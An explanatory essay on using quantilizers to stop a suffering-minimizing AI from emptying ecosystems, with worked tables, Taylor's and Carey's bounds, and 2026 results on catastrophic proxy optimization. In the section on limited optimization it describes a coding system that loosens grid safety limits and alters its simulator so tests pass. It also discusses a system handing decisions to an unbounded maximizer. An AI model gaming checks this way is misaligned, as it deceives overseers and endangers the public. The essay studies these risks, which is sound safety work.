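# Limiting an AI's ecological plans by sampling from human conservation practice

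## Why a suffering-minimizing system might empty ecosystems, and what a quantilizer does

Wild animal suffering is the pain, hunger, fear and illness of animals that live outside human care. Some philosophers and a small research movement argue that people should reduce it, including suffering from natural causes. If someone gave a powerful AI system this task as a single number to minimize, the system might plan to empty ecosystems of animals, which hardly anyone wants, because an ecosystem without animals contains no animal suffering. One possible check is a quantilizer, a decision rule that the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop. In this case, a quantilizer would pick at random among the better-scoring actions that human conservationists and land managers, as a trusted source, would plausibly take, instead of choosing the best-scoring action out of everything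 possible.

Short searches found no published work that applies quantilizers to conservation, so the idea combines two separate literatures. Conservationists already discuss AI, however. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023), for example, covers conservation area management, Earth observation and the limits of AI tools.

### The argument that most wild lives are bad

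The argument starts from the fact that many species produce far more young than can survive. In a population of stable size, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that go on to breed, however many eggs the pair produced, and the rest die before breeding. *Against Nature*, an essay on a philosophy blog, gives the example of tuna, which it says produce ten million eggs a year. That figure comes from a blogger rather than a biologist, but the argument would work with a far smaller one.

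The essay argues that most of these surplus young die within days or weeks from starvation, thirst, disease or predation, and that a week of life cannot make up for such a death. Because animals that die young vastly outnumber those that reach adulthood, the essay concludes that most wild lives contain more suffering than pleasure and that people should reduce the extent of nature.

The argument depends on the young being conscious when they die, and *Against Nature* concedes that most tuna eggs may never become conscious. It also depends heavily on insects and their relatives, which make up most of the animals the essay counts. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications for conservation* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) reports general agreement that mammals and birds are sentient and strong evidence for reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and cephalopods,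 but contested claims for some insects. Researchers also disagree about whether life in the wild is bad on balance, even for animals that clearly feel pain.

### What a score does with an empty valley

A suffering-minimizing AI system could decide to empty an ecosystem without accepting any of this. Suppose a valley holds N animals whose average suffering is s, so total suffering is N × s. A vaccine lowers s a little, but removing all the animals reduces N, and therefore the total, to zero. No programme that leaves animals in the valley can match that while any of them still suffers.

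The numbers below are invented for illustration, in arbitrary units. The last two columns show pleasure minus suffering, first if the valley's animals have mostly bad lives and then if they have mostly good ones.

| Action | Suffering left | Reduction in suffering | Net welfare, bad lives | Net welfare, good lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valley alone | 100 | 0 | 80 − 100 = −20 | 130 − 100 = +30 |
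| Vaccinate against a painful disease | 85 | 15 | 82 − 85 = −3 | 132 − 85 = +47 |
| Remove all the animals | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An action's suffering score, U, is the expected reduction in wild animal suffering from that action. The empty valley scores 100 and the vaccine 15, whether the animals' lives are good or bad, because U doesn't count pleasure. A score that also counts pleasure would rank the empty valley first only if average welfare were still negative after the vaccine. If the vaccine had cut suffering to 80 instead of 85, the net figure in the "bad lives" column would have been +2, and the vaccine would have ranked first on this second score.

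The table leaves out the suffering that removal itself would cause. But a painful cull happens once, while the suffering it prevents would have recurred in every generation, and sterilization would avoid much of the pain. Side effects are a harder problem for the modest option. Critics whom Sandler and Palmer review argue that helping some animals in an ecosystem tends to harm others, so even a vaccination programme may not improve welfare overall. A careful calculation would lower the vaccine's score for such effects, but it would not lower the score for emptying the valley in the same way, because no animals would be left there to harm.

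Philosophers have known a similar argument for seventy years. Negative utilitarianism is usually defined as the moral theory that we should only minimize suffering, and the standard objection is that it implies that people should destroy all sentient life if they could. Simon Knutsson traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own form of consequentialism. R. N. Smart presented it in English in 1958, describing a "benevolent world-exploder" who would be the saviour of mankind "and for that matter of the animals too". Philosophers who raise this objection consider the conclusion so plainly wrong that it discredits the theory. A maximizer, a system that always takes the action with the highest score, has no step at which an absurd conclusion counts against the premise.

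### Two aims for managing an ecosystem

Conservation has mostly focused on species, ecological communities and the processes that sustain them. According to Sandler and Palmer, it sometimes attends to individual animals, such as when a species is so rare that every member matters. The wild animal welfare movement wants ecosystem management to aim at the welfare of individuals instead, regardless of whether a person or a parasite causes their suffering.

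These aims soon conflict, because predation, hunger and competition are essential to ecology and evolution but are also major sources of suffering. Bringing back a lost predator can be a triumph for a conservationist, even though it causes fear and injury that matter to someone who counts individual welfare. Compassionate conservation is a middle position that keeps the aim of conservation but limits how people may pursue it. Sandler and Palmer compare this limit to informed consent in medicine, which restricts what researchers may do to their subjects without changing the purpose of the research.

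For now, most welfare advocates propose modest welfare interventions, which improve animals' lives without eliminating the ecosystem, such as vaccination, contraception and help for animals caught in extreme weather. Their long-term hopes are much larger. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has written of "the gradual supplanting of the natural by the just", and others imagine genetically altering predators so that they no longer hunt. But even these plans are for ecosystems with animals living well in them, and Sandler and Palmer note that the advocates think nobody could responsibly try to carry out these plans yet.

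Sandler and Palmer also describe how critics argue that the view favours emptier ecosystems. If wild animals fare very badly, if no one can do much about it, and if their welfare outranks other environmental values, then the best available policy seems to be to have fewer of them. The huge loss of wild vertebrates over the past fifty years would then look like good news. The critics mean this as a reductio ad absurdum. *Against Nature* more or less accepts the conclusion, and counts the insects that each human life prevents from existing as a point in favour of charities that save human lives.

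### What writers on AI have said

In *The real AI nightmare*, a March 2024 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, Brian Kateman argued that AI should act in the interest of all sentient beings. Kateman, who co-founded a group that campaigns for people to eat fewer animal products, wrote that this might mean, among other things, "destroying nonessential ecosystems to reduce wild animal suffering". He did not say how a system would tell which ecosystems were nonessential.

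*What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, from a newsletter of the animal charity Anima International, arranges possible goals for an AI on a scale from broad principles, such as compassion, to specific outcomes. One goal at the specific end is to abolish wild animal suffering using gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow) or other technologies. The example is partly a warning, since the essay is meant to make readers less certain as they move toward that end of the scale.

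Other writers want AI systems to give animals more weight and have different worries about the wild. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) criticizes most current alignment work for considering almost exclusively human interests. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, wants a superintelligent system to work from the interests of all sentient beings, not only from what humans would want on reflection. He thinks suffering may well predominate in most wild lives and fears that a system with purely human goals would spread such lives to other planets. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* shares that fear, but its author would like nature preserves throughout the universe and believes people could build beautiful ecosystems in which no animal suffers.

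The most cautious of these commentators is the strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, a research organisation. In *Transformative AI and wild animals*, the director writes that advocates feel confident recommending few if any specific interventions, and that scientists know basically nothing about the current welfare of the most numerous animals. Even an AI with sound values would go wrong if it reasoned from data that poor. When asked in the comments about a magic button that would instantly wipe out all wild animals, the director replied, "Personally, I would not push the button."

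A suffering score leaves out that reluctance, along with the worth of a species, the interests of people who live nearby, and whatever pleasure the animals have. These are all part of an action's hidden value, which is everything that matters about the action but is missing from the score, and which can be positive or negative. A depopulation plan, which lowers suffering by removing or sterilizing most of the animals in an ecosystem, could have an excellent score and a terrible hidden value, and a maximizer would choose it on the score alone.

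### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed quantilizers for scores that leave out things that matter. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of another fatal illness. People trying to cure cancer would practically never do that, so a system that bases its actions on what people do is unlikely to do it either. Eliminating animals to end their suffering would exploit a goal in a similar way.

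A quantilizer uses a base distribution, D, which gives the probability that the trusted source would take each action. It draws from the top share of D, and the selection fraction, q, sets the size of that share.

1. List the actions, each with its probability under D and its score U.
2. Sort them from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Go down the list adding up the D probabilities, and stop when the sum reaches q.
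4. Discard everything below that point and draw one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to D. An action that lies wholly above the cut has a probability of D divided by q.

Here are ten things the managers of a nature reserve might do. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Replanting woodland scores below zero because more habitat means more animals, and the score counts only their suffering.

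| Action | Score U | Imitation (D) | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilize nearly every animal in the reserve | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Vaccinate foxes with oral baits | 40 | 3.9% | 39% | 0% |
| Give contraceptives to an overcrowded deer herd | 30 | 6% | 60% | 0% |
| Treat animals injured in storms | 20 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Take down old wire fences | 15 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
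| Dig ponds for dry summers | 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Burn undergrowth to prevent larger fires | 2 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep counting animals and change nothing | 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Replant native woodland | −10 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Bring back a lost predator | −25 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| *Average score of the chosen action* | | *2.9* | *43.6* | *1,000* |

Imitation samples directly from D without using the score. It would sterilize the reserve one time in a thousand, while the maximizer does so every time. But imitation would also change nothing a quarter of the time and make the score worse close to a third of the time.

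For the quantilizer, the running total starts at 0.1% with the depopulation plan, rises to 4% with the fox vaccine and reaches exactly 10% with the deer contraceptives. That equals q, so the other seven actions are excluded. Dividing the three remaining probabilities by 0.1 gives 1% for the depopulation plan, 39% for the vaccine and 60% for the contraceptives. The quantilizer therefore has a 99% chance of choosing a welfare intervention that some managers would have chosen anyway. Its chance of choosing the depopulation plan is ten times that of a system that simply imitates managers, which is the maximum under Taylor's guarantee at this q.

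The cutoff usually falls partway through an action's share of the probability. At q = 0.2, the first four actions add up to 15%, and removing wire fences would bring the total to 25%. The quantilizer therefore counts only half of the 10% for fence removal, which brings the total to 20%, and it removes fences a quarter of the time. The chance of sterilization falls to 0.5%.

A simpler safeguard is to have the system accept any action that scores above some threshold, say 25. Researchers call this satisficing, and MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of it. But a threshold alone gives no reason to prefer the fox vaccine to mass sterilization, since both exceed it. A quantilizer favors the vaccine because it weights actions by D, and managers vaccinate foxes thirty-nine times as often. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a heap of apples to explain the appeal of this approach. If the heap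 is large and only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected it. Keeping only the high-scoring apples makes the heap smaller, so if the rotten apple scores well, it is more likely to be picked.

How much smaller depends on q. At q = 1 the quantilizer keeps the whole list and imitates human practice. At q = 0.001 the running total reaches its limit at the first line of the table, and the quantilizer always sterilizes the reserve, as the maximizer does. Whatever q is, the quantilizer never picks an action to which D gives zero probability, however high the action scores.

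## The case for sampling from human conservation practice

Professional land managers rarely try to remove every animal from the land they manage. A quantilizer that samples from their practice can take any given action at most 1/q times as often as they would, so if they almost never choose a depopulation plan, the quantilizer will seldom choose one either. This limit holds even if the suffering score omits something important. But the case for using a quantilizer also depends on such plans being rare in human practice, which critics dispute.

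### How the limit works

D(a) is the probability that managers would take an action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Q(a) equals D(a)/q if the action is wholly above the cut, is smaller if the cut falls partway through the action's share of the probability, and is zero if the action ranks below the cut. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q always holds. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's results with proofs and calls this inequality the quantilizer property.

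Suppose managers would choose a particular depopulation plan one time in a million, and q is 1%. The quantilizer then chooses that plan with probability at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, however high the plan scores. A maximizer that ranks the plan first chooses it every time.

A slightly different procedure makes it easier to see why. Someone asks 100 randomly chosen managers for one plan each and carries out whichever plan scores highest. However high it scores, the depopulation plan can win only if at least one of the hundred managers proposes it, and the chance of that is just under 100 in a million.

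To get from how often the quantilizer does something to how much harm it does, let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action. Assume for now that hidden value is never positive, so an action can be worse than its score suggests but never better. (Whether conservation is like that is a separate dispute.) The managers' expected hidden cost is the sum of D(a) × c(a) over all actions. For the quantilizer:

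sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ sum of (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × the managers' expected hidden cost

The first step replaces each Q(a) with a value at least as large. Since no c(a) is negative, this cannot lower the total. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of human practice at q = 10%, and at most a hundred times at q = 1%.

Carey turns this into a guarantee about an action's total value, which is its score plus its hidden value. If human practice causes hidden harm of at most k on average, the quantilizer's average total value is at least its average score minus k/q.

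The invented nature reserve from the previous section shows how useful the guarantee is. Sterilizing nearly every animal there scored 1,000, and managers would do it one time in a thousand. If it does hidden harm of 3,000, in the same units as the score, and the other nine actions do none, then k = 3.

| Rule | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.9 | 3 | −0.1 |
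| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 43.6 | 30 | 13.6 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 3,000 | −2,000 |

The quantilizer causes ten times as much hidden harm as the managers, the most the bound allows, but still does better than imitation because its score rises by more than the harm does. If the hidden harm were 5,000 instead of 3,000, the quantilizer would do worse, averaging −6.4 compared with −2.1 for imitation. The guarantee limits harm relative to human practice, but ten times a small harm may still outweigh the extra score.

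### Why no other rule gains more for the same guarantee

Taylor also proved that no cleverer rule could offer the same protection and achieve a higher average score. The proof has two steps.

First, suppose a rule takes one action more than 1/q times as often as managers do. Nobody knows where the hidden costs are, so they might all belong to that action. The rule's expected hidden cost would then be more than 1/q times the managers', and the guarantee would fail. A rule that meets the guarantee must therefore take each action a with probability no higher than the cap D(a)/q.

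The second step is to find the rule with the highest average score under those caps. That rule gives the best-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the second-best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 100%, which is exactly what a quantilizer does. A rule that gives any probability to an action managers would never take has no limit on its hidden harm, because that action could be arbitrarily harmful without affecting the managers' average harm.

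The proof assumes that hidden costs fall wherever they would hurt most. A search for high scores can make this assumption realistic, even though nature isn't trying to trick anyone, because it tends to find actions whose high scores depend on what the score omits. Researchers often describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. In a January 2016 post, *Another view of quantilizers*, Taylor gave the example of a paperclip factory. A factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably quite bad for the owner.

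Taylor then asked how to choose an action when the score doesn't overestimate the true value by much on average across the base distribution, but could be badly wrong about any single action. The most cautious answer is again a quantilizer, except that it should do nothing if it can't guarantee a result above zero.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example of the same problem, with three possible replies to a prompt. An untuned language model gives the first two replies 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flaw in the score rewards the third reply for something irrelevant, so the scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score looks trustworthy on the two common replies because it ranks them correctly, but a system that maximizes the score always gives the third reply, which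 is the worst.

With these numbers, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would give the first reply 96% of the time and the third reply 4% of the time. Its average quality would be 0.88, compared with 0.74 for the untuned model and 0.4 for the maximizer. It does better because the score is accurate for the common replies and wrong only for a rare one.

These results apply to an ideal rule. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey points out that a real system has only samples of what people do and must approximate the rule from them, so it may fall short of the guarantee.

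### Why a penalty for unusual actions is weaker

Subtracting points for rare actions is a more obvious way to discourage strange plans, but it leaves the maximizer in place. The AI still takes whichever action has the highest adjusted score every time.

In the invented reserve, suppose the penalty is λ points for every factor of ten in an action's rarity. Mass sterilization, which managers choose one time in a thousand, loses 3λ. Counting animals and changing nothing, which they choose a quarter of the time, loses about 0.6λ. Sterilization still scores highest for any λ below about 417, so the system always chooses it. Above that, the system always counts animals and changes nothing. It never vaccinates the foxes or gives the deer contraceptives at any value of λ, whereas the quantilizer at q = 0.1 did one or the other 99% of the time.

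The problem gets worse when plans involve continuous quantities, such as the dose of a contraceptive or the line of a fence. The probability that a manager would choose any one exact dose is zero. A rule that settles on a single exact plan therefore takes an action with zero probability under D, and its hidden cost has no limit. Carey shows that this applies to every method that chooses one action by maximizing a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. As far as Carey knew in 2019, all published methods for combining reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) with imitation used such a sum.

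A designer could keep the system from settling on one action by penalizing it according to how far its probabilities across all actions move from the human ones. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Under a KL penalty, the system does best by multiplying each human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's score, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

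This rule randomizes, but it has no fixed cap on how much more often than managers it takes an action. Suppose that an extra 100 points of score makes an action about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. In the reserve, the fox vaccine becomes only about 1.5 times as likely relative to changing nothing. Mass sterilization, which scores 1,000, becomes about 22,000 times as likely and ends up with more than 95% of the probability. A stronger penalty would help, but choosing the right strength requires knowing how extreme the most misleading score is, which a quantilizer's designer doesn't need to know.

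*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a more general reason to stay close to trusted behaviour. If the score's error can't exceed some known function of the distance from a base policy (a rule for choosing actions), then limiting that distance also limits how much the score can overestimate. The paper treats establishing that function for a real score as a separate empirical problem. For a quantilizer, the inequality alone shows that the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of human practice, but someone must still judge whether human practice is a good enough starting point.

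### Why ecosystems suit the argument

The effects of an action on an ecosystem are hard to predict. If a model of a grassland leaves out the owls that eat its voles, a plan to sterilize most of the voles would get the wrong suffering score, and a maximizer would act on the error. A quantilizer uses the score only to rank actions, so a bad forecast can change which actions it favours but can't raise any action's probability above D(a)/q. This bound also limits the expected harm from owls going hungry, even though the model omits them.

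Managers may avoid a plan like that without being able to explain everything that is wrong with it. They know what went badly on similar land, what the law allows and what the neighbours would object to. A score includes little of this knowledge, but it affects what managers do. Carey similarly assumes that a good teacher of an AI system may leave something out of the instructions, provided that the teacher's own behaviour shows it.

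Ecological losses can also be permanent. People can correct a flawed score for sorting emails once they notice its mistakes, but if a system acts on a flawed score for managing wildlife, the last members of a species may die before anyone corrects it. A safeguard that works before anyone has discovered the flaw is then more useful than one that depends on learning from failure. It also makes sense to focus on the worst case, as Taylor's proof does, when one bad draw could do harm that no number of good draws would undo. Whether the protection holds over many decisions matters too, since a low risk on each draw can add up.

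Nobody has to list every value in advance. A farmer may care about water for crops, an ecologist about a rare beetle, and a walker about hearing birds, so they would disagree about the hidden cost of almost any plan. But the bound holds for any hidden costs that are never negative. By each person's own measure, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of human practice. Agreeing on a complete score would be far harder. However, the bound is reassuring only to people who find the present cost tolerable. Someone who thinks managers already do terrible harm is guaranteed only that the expected harm will be at most ten or a hundred times as great, depending on q.

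### Handing the decision to a maximizer

A system that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would easily exceed any threshold. MIRI treats this as an obvious objection to satisficing, and reports Taylor's argument that quantilizers can avoid it because maximizing isn't necessarily an effective way to sample from what people do.

A quantilizer treats handing the reserve over to a maximizer as one more action, with its own probability under D. If one manager in a million would do it, a quantilizer with q = 1% does it on average at most once in 10,000 draws, however well it expects the maximizer to score. This limit matters because delegation is hard to control afterwards. *Embedded Agency* explains that the builder of a more intelligent successor can decide exactly what to build, but the successor may then use its intelligence against the builder.

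The argument fails if delegation becomes normal. Suppose one land manager in a hundred let an optimizing program draw up and carry out their plans. If that option scored highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% could choose it every time, and any hidden harm the program did would count as part of human practice. The guarantee would still hold, but human practice would no longer be a safe baseline.

### A 2026 result on limited optimization

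A flawed score does not always lead to disaster. Some researchers call a score hackable if it ever ranks a worse policy above a better one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a system with a hackable score may end up with a good, bad or catastrophic policy. The case for limiting a maximizer therefore needs a reason to expect catastrophe beyond the fact that the suffering score leaves things out.

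In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives based on the outcomes of an AI system's actions, which they call consequentialist, as opposed to objectives based on the actions themselves, such as a reward for imitating people. A suffering score is consequentialist because it measures only how much suffering is reduced, not how the system reduces it.

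In their model, a designer has true preferences about outcomes but can give the system only an approximate version, the proxy. The system learns how its environment works and then adopts whichever policy does best by the proxy. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- The system knows nothing about its environment or about what the designer wants, and follows the best policy available to it in that state. They give the example of an untrained humanoid robot, which would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless.
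- The system knows its environment very well but pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

They consider situations where the second baseline is far worse than the first, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. Their more realistic example is a coding system that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A system taking random actions could hardly get a single change accepted, so the danger comes from competence, much as it takes a very capable planner to empty an ecosystem.

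Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true preferences that a designer must put into the proxy to keep a fully capable system above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two numbers. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all possible outcomes. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable system could bring about the most easily reached outcome if it tried. The second number is needed because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. For the coding system, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

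How convincing this is depends heavily on the numbers. Performance in the model runs from −1 to 1. If the threshold is 0.5, pursuing an unrelated objective achieves about 0.01, and the easiest outcome is attainable one time in a million, the theorem requires about 2.3 million bits. That is roughly 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, as the coding example assumes, or if the easiest outcome is attainable far less often than one time in a million.

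The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. Real preferences are more connected, so someone who learns that people don't want an empty valley can guess that they don't want an empty wetland either. The results give a reason to distrust a powerful maximizer with a short list of goals, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a suffering-minimizing system is to cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers can usually rule out any particular failure once they have identified it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

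Goldilocks' Law is the theorem most directly relevant to quantilizers. It starts with an even mixture of the policies that look best to a system that knows nothing, and applies a KL penalty for moving away from that mixture. If some of these policies have a chance of turning out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy within that budget and a penalty strength with which the system does better than the uninformed baseline. Weakly optimizing a slightly informative score can therefore favour the better of several tolerable policies without letting the score's flaws outweigh the benefit.

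The case for a quantilizer has the same structure, since a quantilizer also starts from tolerable behaviour and improves on it by a limited amount. But the theorem doesn't cover quantilizers, and its baseline is a system with no knowledge, whereas a quantilizer would start from the practice of people who know their land. The theorem also proves only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, so it gives a designer little help in finding them. Marklund and colleagues add that limiting a system's capabilities limits the value it can produce, and that nobody yet knows how to reduce the risk without losing some of the benefit.

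## The objection that helpful new interventions would be blocked too

An advocate for wild animals could accept the whole case for quantilizers and still dislike the result. The cap on how often a quantilizer takes an action depends on how often human managers take it, not on how much harm it does. A new way of sparing animals pain may be as rare as a plan to empty a valley of wildlife, in which case the same cap applies to both.

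Suppose managers would choose a new vaccine one time in a million, as rarely as they would choose the depopulation plan in the previous section. The same limit applies at q = 1%, so the quantilizer uses the vaccine at most once in 10,000 draws. Even if the vaccine would do 10,000 units of good, it adds at most 1 unit to the average result, and it adds nothing if no manager would ever choose it.

No value of q makes the vaccine a more likely choice than the depopulation plan if the two are equally rare and the depopulation plan scores higher. Suppose the depopulation plan has the highest score and the vaccine the second highest. If the quantilizer picks each of them half the time at q = two in a million, lowering q to one in a million makes it pick the depopulation plan every time.

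Advocates would add that human practice is a poor guide because people have hardly tried to help most wild animals. The philosopher Catia Faria, whom Sandler and Palmer quote, calls nature "a source of permanent suffering and death" for animals and says morality requires a massive shift of resources towards them. If she is right, a system that samples from current practice will continue the neglect she wants to end. It might help foxes and deer, which managers already look after, but it would do little for newly hatched fish or frogs.

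Such a system could miss interventions like releasing sterilized flies, which is now the standard way to fight a parasite called the screwworm. Nobody had done this in 1940, so a quantilizer based on what livestock officials did that year would never have done it either.

### How much precedent real interventions have

Oral rabies vaccination has a long record. Workers scatter vaccine baits, and foxes that eat them become immune. Swiss scientists ran the first field trial in 1978. Other European governments later distributed hundreds of millions of baits, and fox rabies has since disappeared from most of western and central Europe. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, a research summary written for animal advocates, describes the ecological disruption from rabies vaccination as relatively mild.

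Managers have used contraception on a smaller scale, delivering it by injection, dart or edible pellet. On Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland, the US National Park Service has darted wild mares with a contraceptive vaccine since the 1990s, and the herd has shrunk from about 170 horses to fewer than 100. Fewer births leave more food and space for each animal. Luke Hecht of Wild Animal Initiative argues that a small fall in population density might sometimes allow a large rise in welfare. His colleague Simon Eckerström Liedholm considers contraception promising but says it still needs urgent research.

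The campaign against the New World screwworm is much larger. The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its maggots eat the living flesh around the wound, which can kill the animal. To stop the fly, workers breed screwworms in factories, sterilize them and drop them from aircraft. A female mates only once in her life, as a Texas Farm Bureau official explains in HPPR's *Efforts to keep New World screwworms out of Texas* (2026), so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch. With enough sterile males, the population collapses.

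The United States got rid of the screwworm fly in 1966, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America, and officials maintained a barrier of sterile flies in Panama. In the 1960s and 1970s the programme released up to 500 million flies a week, according to Arizona's state veterinarian in KJZZ's *Arizona is working to contain New World screwworm as cases rise* (2026).

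Infestations surged in Panama in 2023, and the fly began moving north again. By the spring of 2025, models predicted that it would reach Texas. The Farm Bureau official credits both governments and Mexican ranchers with delaying it, but it arrived in June 2026, in a South Texas calf. At the time, aircraft were releasing about 4 million sterile flies a week near the border, according to KERA News' *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026), and the government wanted to reach 100 million by the end of the year.

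There were only seven new infestations in August and September combined. The releases seemed to be working, but an entomologist in Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) says the summer was too hot and dry for the flies. Officials confirmed 36 infestations in October and 104 in the first 29 days of November, which brought the total to 191 across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The main obstacle now is a shortage of sterile flies. Arizona's veterinarian puts current capacity at 110 million a week, while Marfa Public Radio gives about 200 million for the plants in Panama and Mexico together. A new plant in South Texas should open in April 2027, but it will take time to reach full production.

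Proposals to change the genes of wild populations have little or no precedent. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen suggests using gene drives to make prey species have fewer young, and David Pearce, who campaigns to abolish suffering, suggests altering predators to live on plants or cultured meat. No land manager does either of these things.

The probabilities below are invented, but their order roughly matches how much precedent each intervention has. When D is larger than q, the cap is above 100% and has no effect.

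| Action | Precedent | D | Highest possible chance at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release sterile screwworm flies in an infested area | National campaigns | 5% | 100% |
| Vaccinate foxes against rabies | National campaigns | 2% | 100% |
| Give contraceptives to a wild herd | Local programmes | 0.5% | 50% |
| Try a new treatment for mange, a painful skin disease | A few trials | 0.01% | 1% |
| Sterilize nearly every animal in a reserve | Almost none | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
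| Spread a gene that lowers the fertility of wild lizards | None | 0% | 0% |

### Good actions done for other reasons

Concern for wild animals explains very little of this precedent. Governments vaccinate foxes mainly to protect people and their pets. The park service limits the Assateague herd to protect the island's plants from grazing. The fight against the screwworm is mostly meant to protect cattle, and the Texas Farm Bureau official projected livestock losses of well over $8.5 billion if the fly arrived. *USDA Confirms New World Screwworm in Arizona*, an announcement from USDA APHIS, the federal agency in charge of the response, does list animal suffering among the harms, along with economic damage.

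For a quantilizer, these reasons make no difference, because D includes managers' actions but not their motives. If officials release sterile flies to save calves, the release is already in the base distribution, and a suffering score that also counts deer and elk can rank it near the top. Advocates therefore only need managers to have carried out a helpful intervention for some reason, even if the managers don't share their values.

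This answers a large part of the objection, but motives still affect where people act and which animals they help. Officials vaccinate foxes where rabies threatens people rather than where foxes suffer most. Officials also kept the screwworm barrier in Panama to protect the countries to the north, while the parasite continued to infest wild animals in South America. A quantilizer can take a familiar action up to 1/q times as often as people do, but it can't take that action in a place, or for a species, where people never would.

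The same bias affects the data behind the suffering score. Only two of the 191 recorded screwworm infestations were in elk, and most of the others were in livestock and pets. People inspect their own animals far more often than they inspect elk, so the true share of wild victims is probably higher.

### One action, two descriptions

Wiping out the screwworm would end a horrible form of suffering and remove a species. Sandler and Palmer use the fly to illustrate many advocates' belief that people should eliminate such a parasite if doing so doesn't cause more suffering elsewhere, including to the parasites themselves if they can suffer. Someone who thinks every species is valuable for its own sake would consider the extinction a loss, though perhaps one worth accepting.

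A quantilizer can't settle this disagreement. In southern Texas in late 2026, releasing sterile flies is close to standard practice, so the cap barely restricts it and a high suffering score would make it a likely choice. An advocate can fairly cite that choice as proof that the check allows large welfare gains, while a conservationist can cite it as proof that the check lets people's machines remove a species from a continent.

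Removing the screwworm is still very different from a depopulation plan, because it takes away one parasite and leaves its hosts alive. The method would also be hard to use on those hosts. Releasing sterile males works because a female screwworm mates only once, whereas a doe that mates with a sterile buck can mate again with a fertile one.

But saving the hosts has other consequences. Faunalytics points out that when people save deer from starving in winter, more deer compete for the same scarce food the following year. Deer that escape screwworm could face the same problem. If the overall benefit of even such an obviously helpful intervention is hard to estimate, the gains from more ambitious ones may be impossible to predict.

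### Whether the blocked interventions would have helped

In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves (2018) accept that people have a reason to prevent suffering in the wild. But they argue that a large intervention is justified only if we can be confident it won't make things worse, and that ecosystems are too unpredictable to allow this confidence now or in the foreseeable future.

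One of Delon and Purves's main examples is Johannsen's gene drive. Johannsen cites a study of wall lizards in which only 48 of 194 young reached maturity, and he suggests that most of the others died terribly. If a gene drive made lizards lay fewer eggs, fewer young would die this way. However, having many young helps a species survive disease, predators and changes in its habitat, so the altered lizards might die out, and the animals that eat them might then starve. Johannsen proposes engineering plants that predators can eat. Delon and Purves reply that the predators would also have to want the plants and stop hunting, and that the new plants might compete with those the prey need. A second gene drive could overwrite an unwanted gene, but it might not undo the damage to the ecosystem.

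More broadly, they worry that an ecosystem can shift abruptly from one state to another once it passes some threshold. Losing a species is more likely to cause such a shift if no other species fills the same ecological role. Nobody has tested models of what would happen after changes as new as these, and climate change makes forecasting harder still.

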